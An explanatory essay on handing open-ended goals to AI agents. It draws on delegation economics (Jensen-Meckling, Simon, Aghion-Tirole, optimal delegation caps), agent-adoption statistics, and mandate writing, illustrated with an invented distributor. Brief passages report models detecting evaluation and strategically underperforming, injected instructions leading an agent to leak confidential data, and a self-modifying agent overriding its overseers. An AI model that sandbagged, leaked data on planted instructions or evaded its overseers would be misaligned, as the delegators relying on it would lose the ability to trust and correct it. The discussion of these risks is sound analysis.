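# Delegating open-ended goals to AI agents in organizations

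## What changes when an AI agent is given a goal instead of a task

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as sending email, buying goods or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent can work for hours on a single instruction, and the person who gave the instruction may see little besides the result. Businesses first gave agents narrow tasks, such as matching invoices to orders. Some now also give them goals that a director would give a department head, such as cutting supplier costs, and leave the agents to work out how.

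Researchers in economics and management have long studied delegation, and many of the problems with AI agents also arise when people delegate to each other. Economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that receives it the agent. Since "agent" now also means a kind of software, "delegator" is a clearer term for the person or organization that hands over the work, and "delegate" for the human or AI that receives it.

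### The scale from task to goal

A bounded task is work whose steps or finished result the delegator can state in advance and check. An open-ended goal is a result to pursue, where the delegate chooses the means and often the subgoals. The mandate is the goal together with the authority, limits and reporting duties that come with it. Permission, by contrast, is whatever the agent's accounts and tools technically allow. An agent whose login lets it sign any contract has permission to sign one even if its mandate forbids it, but it would be overstepping if it signed.

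Instructions to an AI agent fall on a scale from the strictest task to the loosest goal. In an invented example, a distributor spends $10 million a year on supplies. Its AI agent starts out matching suppliers' invoices to the company's orders. Later the managing director tells it to cut supplier spending by 5%, or $500,000, in a year. The table places these two instructions on the scale, among others the company might give.

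| Kind of delegation | The delegator fixes | The delegate chooses | Instruction in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Every step | Nothing | Compare quantity and price on each invoice with the order; pay if they match, otherwise send it to a clerk |
| Task with free choice of steps | The finished result | The steps | Find out why last month's invoices and orders disagree, and correct the records |
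| Goal with free choice of means | The goal and its subgoals | The means | Take $300,000 off packaging costs and $200,000 off warehouse supplies |
| Goal with free choice of subgoals | The overall goal | The subgoals and the means | Cut supplier spending by $500,000 |

Some management advice pushes companies toward the bottom of this table. In *Agentic AI in the Loop* (2025), published by the operations research society INFORMS, Srikrishnan Ganesan, who runs the software vendor Rocketlane, urges managers to tell agents what they want done instead of scripting the steps. His example is a services team that used to spend 45 minutes on manual updates whenever a colleague left. The team built an agent that replans the work after a single instruction saying who is leaving and in how many days. This is still a task, although the agent chooses the steps, because a manager can check whether the new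 plan has someone on every project. Product literature also uses the word "goal" loosely. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes "goals and loops" as features that keep an agent working until a task is finished.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, attribute the novelty to the software itself. A system with what they call open-ended agency picks and revises its own course of action. It produces outputs whose truth or fitness can be hard to establish, and it may act differently after the vendor updates the model or someone gives it more tools. By their definition, nobody can fully specify what such a system will do beforehand or fully verify it afterwards. But the assignment is separate from the system, and the delegator controls the assignment. The same agent can be assigned to match invoices or to look for savings, and the two assignments differ in how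 many of the agent's choices the delegator has already made.

### The decisions that pass to the agent

While the agent in the invented company matches invoices, it makes one kind of decision: two records agree or they don't. A clerk can pull any invoice from the file and check the answer in minutes. The instruction to save $500,000 hands over a great deal more, most of it formerly the business of a purchasing manager:

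- which suppliers to press for discounts, which to drop, and which newcomers to trust;
- whether the money comes from lower prices, smaller orders, cheaper materials or some mixture;
- how much risk of running out of stock to accept in return for buying less;
- what to tell suppliers during a negotiation, including whether to bluff about rival offers;
- whether to sign a long contract for a bigger discount;
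- whether to take savings this year that will raise costs next year;
- what counts as a saving at all;
- when to stop and ask a person before acting, a step known as escalation.

Suppose a packaging supplier offers a large discount in return for a three-year exclusive contract. The discount counts toward the agent's target. The managing director would turn the offer down because she intends to change the packaging next year, but nothing in the mandate covers contract length. This is a specification gap, the difference between the written mandate and what the delegator would want in a case it does not cover. Bounded tasks have such gaps too, such as an invoice in a foreign currency that the procedure does not cover, but the agent meets them only occasionally. An agent with an open-ended goal spends most of its time on cases nobody wrote down.

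### What delegation costs

Economists' standard way of counting the cost of such arrangements comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, a study of owners and managers in corporations. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. If each side pursues its own interests, they argue, the delegate will not always do what is best for the delegator. Both sides can spend money to narrow the difference, and some of it will usually remain. Hence their sum:

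agency costs = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

Monitoring cost is what the delegator spends to keep the delegate acting in the delegator's interest. Jensen and Meckling include budget restrictions and operating rules in monitoring, as well as observation. A spending cap on an AI agent therefore counts as monitoring, and so does the hour a manager spends reading its log. Bonding cost is what the delegate spends to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or that the delegator will be compensated if it does. An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot post a bond. Its vendor might offer a warranty or buy insurance, and would presumably recover the expense in the price. Residual loss is the value still lost to the delegate's choices despite monitoring and bonding.

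Some invented figures show how the distributor's agency costs add up. Suppose the best decisions open to the company would have saved $450,000 over the year with no side effects, though nobody knew that when the managing director chose the target. The AI agent saves $500,000, as instructed, and the purchasing accounts show the target met in full. But one of its new suppliers delivers late, and the distributor loses $120,000 of profit on missed sales. The true gain is $380,000, so the residual loss is $70,000. Adding $40,000 for the staff time and software needed to monitor the agent, and $10,000 for a vendor's warranty, brings agency costs to $120,000.

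Jensen and Meckling had people in mind, and parts of their theory do not apply to software. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so compensation policy, one of the controls they list, cannot influence it. Its choices may diverge from the delegator's interests even without self-interest, because the instruction left something out. The resulting losses are still agency costs, which Jensen and Meckling find in any cooperative effort, even two professors writing a paper together. A distributor loses the same $70,000 whether an agent misreads an instruction or a buyer favors a friend's firm.

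### Why leave the decisions open

These costs might lead a delegator to specify everything, and Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, worked out when that is a mistake by comparing two contracts. In a sales contract, the buyer pays for a particular piece of work described at signing. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow orders the employer has not yet thought of.

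Simon distinguishes a sales contract, which specifies the worker's action at the outset, from an employment contract, which specifies a wage and a set of possible actions from which the boss later chooses. In a passage that Aghion and Tirole quote in *Formal and Real Authority*, he writes that the worker will accept authority only within an "area of acceptance". For example, an employee hired as a buyer may have agreed to negotiate prices or inspect deliveries as needed, but not to drive the boss's children to school.

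The employer gains by waiting to choose the worker's task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human buyer at the distributor produces $300 of value by negotiating on a day when market prices move and $100 on a quiet day, while inspecting deliveries is worth $200 on any day. The two kinds of day are equally common. If the distributor has to fix the buyer's work in advance, it gets an average of $200 a day from either job. If it can choose each morning, it gets $300 on half the days and $200 on the rest, or $250 on average. Leaving the choice open is therefore worth $50 a day. The worker worries that the employer will use the same freedom to give orders that suit only the employer. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt summarize Simon's problem as a trade-off between flexibility and the risk that the employer will abuse it.

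Invoice matching resembles the sales contract, since the distributor describes the work beforehand and gets what it described. An open-ended goal resembles employment, with the limits in the mandate serving as the area of acceptance. But in Simon's account the boss makes the later choice and the limits protect the worker, whereas here the AI agent makes that choice, so the limits have to protect the boss. The managing director who asks for $500,000 in savings gets the benefit of flexibility without making daily decisions, and so may never learn that a decision was needed.

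Firms face a version of this problem whenever they hire a purchasing manager. It is manageable largely because a person knows many things without being told, for instance that the company does not lie to suppliers, or that a three-year commitment should be discussed with the director first. Lou and colleagues make the related point that shared norms and personal accountability do not constrain AI agents in the same way as human teammates. An AI agent may well have absorbed many of those norms in training, but the distributor cannot assume that it absorbed the ones that matter here.

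The work of Simon and of Jensen and Meckling raises three questions for anyone who delegates a goal. The first is what the agent will do in the specification gaps, where the mandate gives no answer and the agent has to choose. The second is who will answer for those choices. When a clerk follows an order, someone gave that order, but nobody ordered the three-year packaging contract. The director set a target, the IT department opened the accounts, the vendor supplied the model, and perhaps a clerk clicked "approve". Responsibility can spread over so many people and systems that nobody clearly answers for the result, which is called accountability diffusion. The obvious remedy is a named owner, one person who answers for the agent's mandate and has the power to change or stop it. The third question is how much time, skill and money it takes to know what the agent did and whether it was acceptable,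 which is called the monitoring burden. Checking an invoice takes minutes, but checking whether dropping a supplier was wise may take a purchasing expert most of a day. If every choice needs that much attention, the company gains little by delegating the work.

### How far organizations have moved

The strongest evidence on how people use agents comes from the logs of the companies that sell them, because logs record what users did rather than what survey respondents believe or remember. But each set of logs covers only one vendor's products, and the vendor takes part in the analysis.

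In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. By June 2026, 17.3% of OpenAI's active users with organizational accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. Measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, Codex rather than ChatGPT produced 26.8% of the average engineer's AI output but only 1.9% of the average legal worker's. Among Codex users with personal accounts, the share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated those hours from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

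A job can be long without being open-ended. Rewriting a large program until it passes an existing set of tests might take a person a week, but it is still a bounded task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to measuring freedom of choice by rating, from 1 to 5, how much the AI decides on its own. Calculations and translations rate lowest, while apps, games and presentations rate high. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in its chat and Cowork products, and about two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, so the product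 seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability. A company could therefore give AI more freedom to decide simply by changing tools, without anyone choosing to do so.

Software is still the main use of AI agents. Coding and the operation of computer systems and agents account for nearly 75% of the agentic messages that OpenAI sampled from business customers. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, put software engineering at nearly half of agents' tool calls. OpenAI attributes this to code having clear context and tests, while much other office work is hard to specify and lacks clear criteria for checking the result. Goals differ from tasks in the same two ways. Agent use is nonetheless spreading beyond software. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports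 that weekly business users of Codex grew 108-fold from February in legal roles and 5-fold in engineering, though the legal figure mostly reflects how few legal users there were in February.

Survey answers give a broader picture but need more caution. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents somewhere in the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares were lower for individual business functions, ranging from 12% in IT to about 5% in supply chain and inventory management and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest.

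Nearly nine in ten of these respondents also said their organizations regularly use AI of some kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for billion-dollar companies, and most hold senior posts, whereas the Census sample includes all kinds of small employers. The Census is therefore the better guide to the ordinary firm, even with a response rate of around 10%.

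*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Census answers and finds that 66% of the firms using AI do so only to augment tasks. Firms are least likely to use AI in sourcing, distribution and production. The share of firms using AI is 18%, but it rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because those that use AI are larger than average. Wholesalers lag behind the economy as a whole, and many small and midsize distributors remain at an early stage, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). The invented distributor, with an AI agent in charge of its supplier spending, would be unusual both for its industry and for the function it chose.

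None of these studies counts how many organizations give agents open-ended goals. About 80% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said their companies pursue efficiency with AI, but a company can do that by giving its agents only bounded tasks. Evidence on agents given a business goal comes mostly from individual trials, such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop.

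## Deciding whether to delegate the goal

Because there have been so few trials, a manager deciding whether to give an AI agent a goal has to rely mostly on economists' research on human delegates. The basic trade-off in that research is that a delegate who knows more than the delegator can make better decisions but may want something different. Giving the delegate freedom to use its knowledge also gives it freedom to pursue what it wants. The invented distributor's AI agent can read every quote from every supplier, which the managing director will never have time to do, but its target is based on discounts and leaves out late deliveries.

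### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one. His boss can also investigate, though this takes time, and she can always overrule him. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she is better off approving his recommendation, because a project she chose blindly would probably turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps formal authority.

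Whether she should give it up depends on what each arrangement is worth to her, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation:

boss keeps the right to decide: E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B

subordinate gets the right to decide: e × a × B + (1 − e) × E × B

Here B is the profit from the boss's favorite project, E is her chance of learning enough to find it, e is the subordinate's chance of learning enough to find his own favorite, and a is the fraction of B that his favorite brings her on average. Suppose, with invented values, that B is $100,000, E is 0.3, e is 0.8 and a is 0.7. The boss can then expect $69,200 if she keeps the right to decide and $62,000 if she gives it up. The difference comes entirely from cases in which both have learned enough and disagree. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to learn about the projects. If that made him certain to be informed,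 raising e to 1, the boss could expect $70,000 from delegating, slightly more than the $69,200 from keeping control.

Giving up the right to overrule an AI agent would not make it investigate harder, because it does not investigate to get its way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a company therefore has little to gain by giving up that right. It is more likely to make the mistake of keeping the right but losing control in practice. Aghion and Tirole show that real authority shifts to the subordinate when the boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent, and an AI agent can send its boss more proposals in a morning than a human buyer could in a month.

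### What a biased delegate costs

A different model, standard in this literature, measures how far a delegate's choices stray from the right ones. Suppose the managing director must decide how hard to press suppliers, on a scale where 0 means accepting their current terms and 1 is the hardest bargaining that could ever be right. The right point depends on market facts she doesn't know, and to her it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the right point, so an error of 0.4 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.2. The AI agent knows the right point but always aims 0.2 above it, because only savings count toward its target. Economists call this 0.2 gap the delegate's bias.

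If the director decides alone, her best choice is 0.5. Her average loss is the average of (x − 0.5)² as the right point x runs from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she leaves the decision to the expert agent, its bias makes it miss x by exactly 0.2 every time. The loss is then 0.2², or 0.04, less than half the average loss from her own unbiased guess.

She can do better still by forbidding any decision above 0.8. When the right point is below 0.6, the cap changes nothing and the loss is still 0.04. When the right point is between 0.6 and 1, the agent would like to go past 0.8 and has to stop there. Its error then lies somewhere between 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low, and the average square of such an error is 0.2²/3, or about 0.0133. The right point falls in the lower range 60% of the time and in the upper range 40% of the time, so:

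average loss = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0133 ≈ 0.029

The cap helps because, in the upper range, a fixed decision of 0.8 is right on average, while the agent's own choice would always be too high. The director loses some of the agent's knowledge there but removes the bias. No decision ends up further from the right point than it would be without the cap. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best cap should equal the average of the right points at which it stops the agent. A cap of c stops the agent whenever the right point is above c − 0.2, and those points average (c − 0.2 + 1)/2. Setting that equal to c gives 0.8.

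The economist Bengt Holmström posed this problem in his 1977 and 1984 work. As Ball and Gao recount, he proved that under these assumptions a delegator does best to permit a single unbroken range of decisions. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set of permitted decisions under much looser assumptions and found that a single range is still best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

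The director could also ask the agent for advice and make the decision herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that she does better to delegate, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. A biased adviser who expects the director to follow his advice will exaggerate, and a director who knows this will discount what she hears. In Crawford and Sobel's classic version of the game, the adviser can credibly send only vague messages. With a bias of 0.2, he can report only whether the right point is above or below 0.1. The director picks 0.05 when she hears "below" and 0.55 when she hears "above". An adviser who sees a right point of exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, midway between her two responses, so he gains nothing by lying. Choosing the middle of a range of width w adds w³/12 to the average loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12,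 or about 0.061.

If free delegation costs the distributor the same $70,000 of residual loss as in the earlier invented example, an error of 1 on the scale would cost $1.75 million.

| Arrangement | Average loss in the model | Loss for the invented distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Director decides alone | 0.083 | $146,000 |
| Director decides on the agent's advice | 0.061 | $106,000 |
| Agent decides freely | 0.040 | $70,000 |
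| Agent decides, up to a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 | $51,000 |

This ranking leaves out the $50,000 that the distributor was paying for monitoring and a warranty. With that added, free delegation costs $120,000, more than the $106,000 lost by asking for advice, if advice needs no monitoring or warranty. Capped delegation costs $101,000, which is still the least, but the margin is so small that the value of the director's own hours would probably decide the choice. The ranking also depends on the size of the bias, since free delegation beats deciding alone only when the bias is below about 0.29 (the square root of 1/12), but delegation with the best cap does so up to a bias of 0.5.

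People only partly follow the theory. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), laboratory subjects played managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests clashed. With a 60% chance of agreement, a manager could expect 60 points from leaving all three projects open, 70 from ruling out the one that hurt her most in a clash, and 64 from ruling out two. Managers who delegated set tighter limits when a clash was more likely, but managers' choice between delegating and asking for advice showed no significant trend as interests diverged. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when interests clashed, so advice was worth more than the simplest version of the theory predicts.

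### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

In Alonso and Matouschek's model, the delegator can only choose which decisions to permit, and cannot pay the delegate more for one decision than for another. This assumption simplifies how organizations deal with human employees but is accurate for AI agents, so the theory of limits may fit AI agents better than the managers and officials for whom economists devised it. Other parts of the literature fit AI agents less well. For example, Ball and Gao find that a delegator may want to forbid the decision an uninformed delegate would make, to give the delegate a reason to find out more. Forbidding that decision for this reason serves no purpose with an agent that does not bear the cost of its own research.

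Money can still influence the vendor. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that a company buying AI services usually cannot see which model does the work, so the provider can save money by covertly substituting a cheaper one. They study contracts that pay the provider according to the quality of the work, and find that the cost of checking can cancel the gain. In one of their examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the customer must spend another 1 on an inspection to recognize it, so she pays 2 in total and gains nothing. Delegating a purchasing goal would be just as pointless if only a consultant could judge the results and the consultant's fee used up the gain.

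Dessein's argument against asking for advice looks weaker for AI. It depends on an adviser who expects the director to discount his advice and exaggerates to compensate. If an AI agent always recommends 0.2 too much and does not adjust to her discounting, the director can subtract 0.2 and lose nothing. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme, though Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, built a model in which that result fails. This argument also matters less if the delegate does not tailor its proposals to get past a veto. But delegators can't safely assume that an AI agent won't behave strategically. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, or strategically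 underperformed. For an ordinary purchasing decision, though, a constant bias seems more likely than strategic distortion. In that case, the best reason to delegate to an AI agent rather than consult it is to save the director time, since the agent's advice may be nearly as good as its decisions.

A company can subtract an agent's bias only if it knows what the bias is, and the theory fits AI agents least well on this point. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a company which adopts a commercial model also takes on value judgments that the vendor trained into it, which the company can neither see nor renegotiate. Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas, changing the context to see whether their recommendations would change. Two of the four were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor shapes a model's values.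 The aligned version was much less likely to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Park also had the models rank the claims of different stakeholders, and found that alignment training changed the ranking but did not make it neutral. The evidence on the commercial models is less direct, because only the vendors can run the versions from before alignment training.

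Suppose the director doesn't know the agent's bias and thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but free delegation now loses 0.08 on average, twice as much as before and almost as much as deciding alone. The best cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72 and cuts the loss to 0.044. Taking the agent's advice and subtracting 0.2 loses no more than 0.04. Uncertainty about the agent is therefore a reason to set tighter limits or keep the decision, even when the average bias is no higher. A vendor's update can also change the bias after the director has set the cap. If the bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4 unnoticed, the loss would rise to 0.16 under free delegation but only to 0.088 under the old cap of 0.8.

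These models have one delegate, whereas a company may run many copies of the same AI agent. Suppose ten human buyers each misjudge their yearly needs by $10,000, with each equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the others. Many of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about $32,000. If ten copies of one AI model all make the same $10,000 mistake, the total is off by $100,000. A good record in one department is therefore no reason to expect the same agent's mistakes to average out across ten. Tomašev and colleagues warn that across an economy, reliance on a few underlying models could make failures cascade.

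In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss controls a decision only if she has learned enough to judge it. Software can record every step an agent takes at almost no cost, but she learns nothing from the log unless she reads it. If the distributor's agent makes 200 purchasing decisions a week and each takes 15 minutes to check, a full review takes 50 hours a week. A director who plans to rely on approving every decision should first calculate how long the reviews will take.

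### A task, a goal or neither

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for deciding what to delegate to an AI agent and on what terms. They list eleven characteristics of the work, including its complexity, duration, cost and criticality, meaning how bad a failure would be. Their terms "atomic execution" and "open-ended delegation" correspond to delegating tasks and delegating goals. No trials support the framework, but economics research gives good support to two of the eleven characteristics.

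One consideration is verifiability, or how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so it hardly matters who wrote it, but for open-ended research the delegator needs either a delegate she trusts or a lot of expensive oversight, because the results are hard to verify. This is the same inspection problem that Saig and colleagues describe.

The other is reversibility, the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. Aghion and Tirole explain why this matters with what they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss may stop him later, at some loss. If cancelling an order costs $20,000, the director will live with a $5,000 mistake and cancel a $60,000 one. The agent can still act quickly, and she avoids the worst outcomes. If nothing can reverse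 the order, her right to intervene later is useless, and the agent has full authority regardless of the mandate's wording. Reversibility and verifiability also depend on each other, because a mistake gets corrected only if someone notices it and can still undo it.

Tomašev and colleagues would go further and make verification a condition of delegating at all. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator whose work is too subjective, costly or complex to check keeps dividing it until each piece can be checked. That is good advice for software, where tests can check the pieces. Applied strictly to purchasing, it would turn most goals back into tasks. Dividing the work further won't let the director check this month whether dropping a supplier was wise, because that depends on how the replacement performs next winter. She has to accept some decisions that she can check only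 roughly or late, and make sure the company could recover if they turn out to be wrong.

A workable rule is to delegate a task when someone can state the finished result and check it, especially if the delegator already knows how the work should go. Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep the decisions they understand best, because a subordinate's initiative adds little there. Delegating a goal makes sense when the agent knows or can find out things that the delegator can't, when bad choices show up soon, and when the agent's likely gains outweigh the trouble of undoing them. Neither is worth delegating when an error could stay hidden until it did serious and permanent harm, or when explaining the job takes longer than doing it.

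Supplier spending looks like one goal but contains decisions of each kind.

| Decision in the invented company | How the director could check it | What undoing it would take | What to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies tape and pallets this month | Compare prices and delivery dates with other quotes | Ordering elsewhere next month | A goal, with limits |
| Whether to sign a three-year contract for custom packaging | Hard to judge before the company's needs change | A cancellation fee, possibly a large one | A task: collect the bids and recommend one |
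| Who makes the brake parts for the forklifts | A bad part may look fine until it fails | Nothing undoes an injury | Neither |

Aghion and Tirole note that companies very often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep central control of long-term investment and of decisions that affect the whole firm's image or strategy. The packaging contract belongs in the second group, although it comes to a purchasing manager. Cheaper brake parts might save a few thousand dollars a year, which would not justify even a small chance of a serious accident.

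If the director delegates only part of the work, the savings target also needs to change. Suppose the distributor spends $6 million of its $10 million on standard supplies that it reorders every month. A 5% saving on those is $300,000. If the director gives the agent only the standard supplies but leaves the target at $500,000, she raises the agent's bias, in the model's terms, by requiring it to save more than 8% on everything it buys.

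### How much freedom to allow

Some researchers think companies restrict AI agents too much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but if the models' ability had been the only limit, it should have jumped with each new model. Users must therefore have been giving earlier models less autonomy than they could handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

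Aghion and Tirole's work also supports this side. If overloaded managers approve most proposals unread, the approval step adds delay but no control, and organizations lose little by removing it. Organizations also seem to have room to loosen their controls. Anthropic's classifier detected signs of at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, on 80% of the actions that agents took through its public interface, and labeled only 0.8% of actions irreversible. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They appear to have replaced some of their step-by-step approval with interrupting the agent when needed.

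The evidence for an overhang comes mostly from programming, where tests catch many mistakes and programmers can restore earlier versions. Users also gave agents more freedom when they judged it safe, so their good results are weak evidence of what would happen if they did so in every case. Spare capability is also not in itself a reason to use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. There can be good reasons to require a user's approval for a very capable agent's work, just as many very capable people need approval for theirs.

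On the other side, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as they give a system more control. Errors accumulate from step to step, and people come to trust the system too much. An outsider might secretly give an agent instructions to leak confidential information, then use that information to harm the owner and find new victims. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, because such a system could override the people in charge of it. This is the most persuasive part of their case, since people can correct most mistakes but might not be able to correct that one. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

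Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at full autonomy, so someone could accept their whole argument and still delegate the goal. The level just below full autonomy in their ranking is a "multi-step agent", for which people decide what functions exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. The distributor's agent could pursue its savings target at that level, with tools for requesting quotes and placing limited orders and no means of giving itself new ones. Anthropic does not argue for removing people, and says that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The two sides disagree about who has to prove what before an agent gets more freedom, and neither has the evidence to settle it. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research for the values at stake, but did not measure how often harm occurs at each level.

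Better evidence could change minds on both sides. Those who see an overhang should reconsider if companies outside software loosened control and their losses grew faster than their savings. The most convincing test would give the same agent similar decisions, require approval for a random half, and compare the results after a year, including problems such as late deliveries that the agent's target leaves out. Opponents of full autonomy should reconsider if agents with wide freedom proved no more harmful per decision than supervised ones, and if people could still stop them in realistic conditions, including deliberate attacks. Showing this would take a very long record because the harms they worry about are rare and severe. After 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would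 take about 300,000 decisions without a disaster, or almost 29 years for the hypothetical distributor's agent at 200 decisions a week.

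## Writing the mandate

Once the managing director of the invented distributor has decided to delegate a goal, she has to put it into words. "Cut supplier spending by $500,000 this year" takes one line. But even a book-length mandate would leave out some of what she would want the agent to respect along the way, because much of that depends on offers, shortages and disputes that haven't happened yet.

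### Why no mandate is complete

Economists first studied this problem in contracts between companies. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) assume that nobody can describe in advance how every decision should depend on events. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call the powers listed in a contract "specific rights" and the power to decide everything else "residual rights", and they define ownership as holding the residual rights.

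A mandate for an AI agent needs its own rule about who decides unlisted cases. The distributor owns the purchasing accounts, but the agent is negotiating when a supplier offers a three-year contract, and it will decide whether to accept unless it has instructions to ask. The agent holds the residual rights if it may do anything the director hasn't forbidden. Limiting it to what she has expressly allowed gives her those rights, but she will then often have to answer its questions. An intermediate rule would let the agent decide unlisted matters that cost less than, say, $1,000 to undo.

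Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this reasoning to AI. Developers train some AI systems with numerical scores called reward functions, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function that omits something people care about to an incomplete contract. Both have gaps for similar reasons. People fail to foresee a situation, or decide it isn't worth the trouble of writing down. They may want things that nobody can measure or describe precisely. Sometimes they leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

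Some gaps in a mandate are sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that the director could write clauses for 100 unlikely events, each with a 1% chance of happening this year and a cost of $5,000 if the agent handles it badly. Each clause would prevent an average loss of $50 but take an hour of her time, worth $120, so she should write none of them. Yet if the events are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, so she will probably face a case the mandate doesn't cover, even though she was right to leave it out.

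### How people fill the gaps

Employees usually deal with gaps without noticing them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from AI safety research, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then has to work in a room with a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it. She knows that the owner could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and a court can settle disputes about them.

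Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this outside system of law and custom makes it rational to sign an incomplete contract. They expect AI systems to need to draw on it too, but doubt that developers can simply copy a community's norms into a machine. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed, but wrong again if the patients believed the vase was sacred.

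The robot in the example learned from a score alone. An agent running on a current language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is much more likely to know to go around the vase. But it lacks the human mover's fear of the consequences. Training may have given it dispositions that work as well as fear, though Park's experiments suggest that a company cannot easily see or change them.

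The human mover also knows the people she works for. A buyer with five years at the distributor would know that the director plans to change the packaging, and that one of the more expensive suppliers kept delivering through a flood when the others stopped. The agent has this information only if someone tells it or puts it in a file it can read. A mandate for an AI agent can therefore be fairly brief about common sense, but it needs to include far more local knowledge than anyone would write down for a colleague.

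### When the target leaves out part of the job

The most damaging gap is often in the target itself. Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated in 1995) describes organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. One insurance company judged how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, but customers complained only when they received too little. The staff also had to pay a certain percentage of claims within two days, which left little time to ask a doctor which operation had taken place. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

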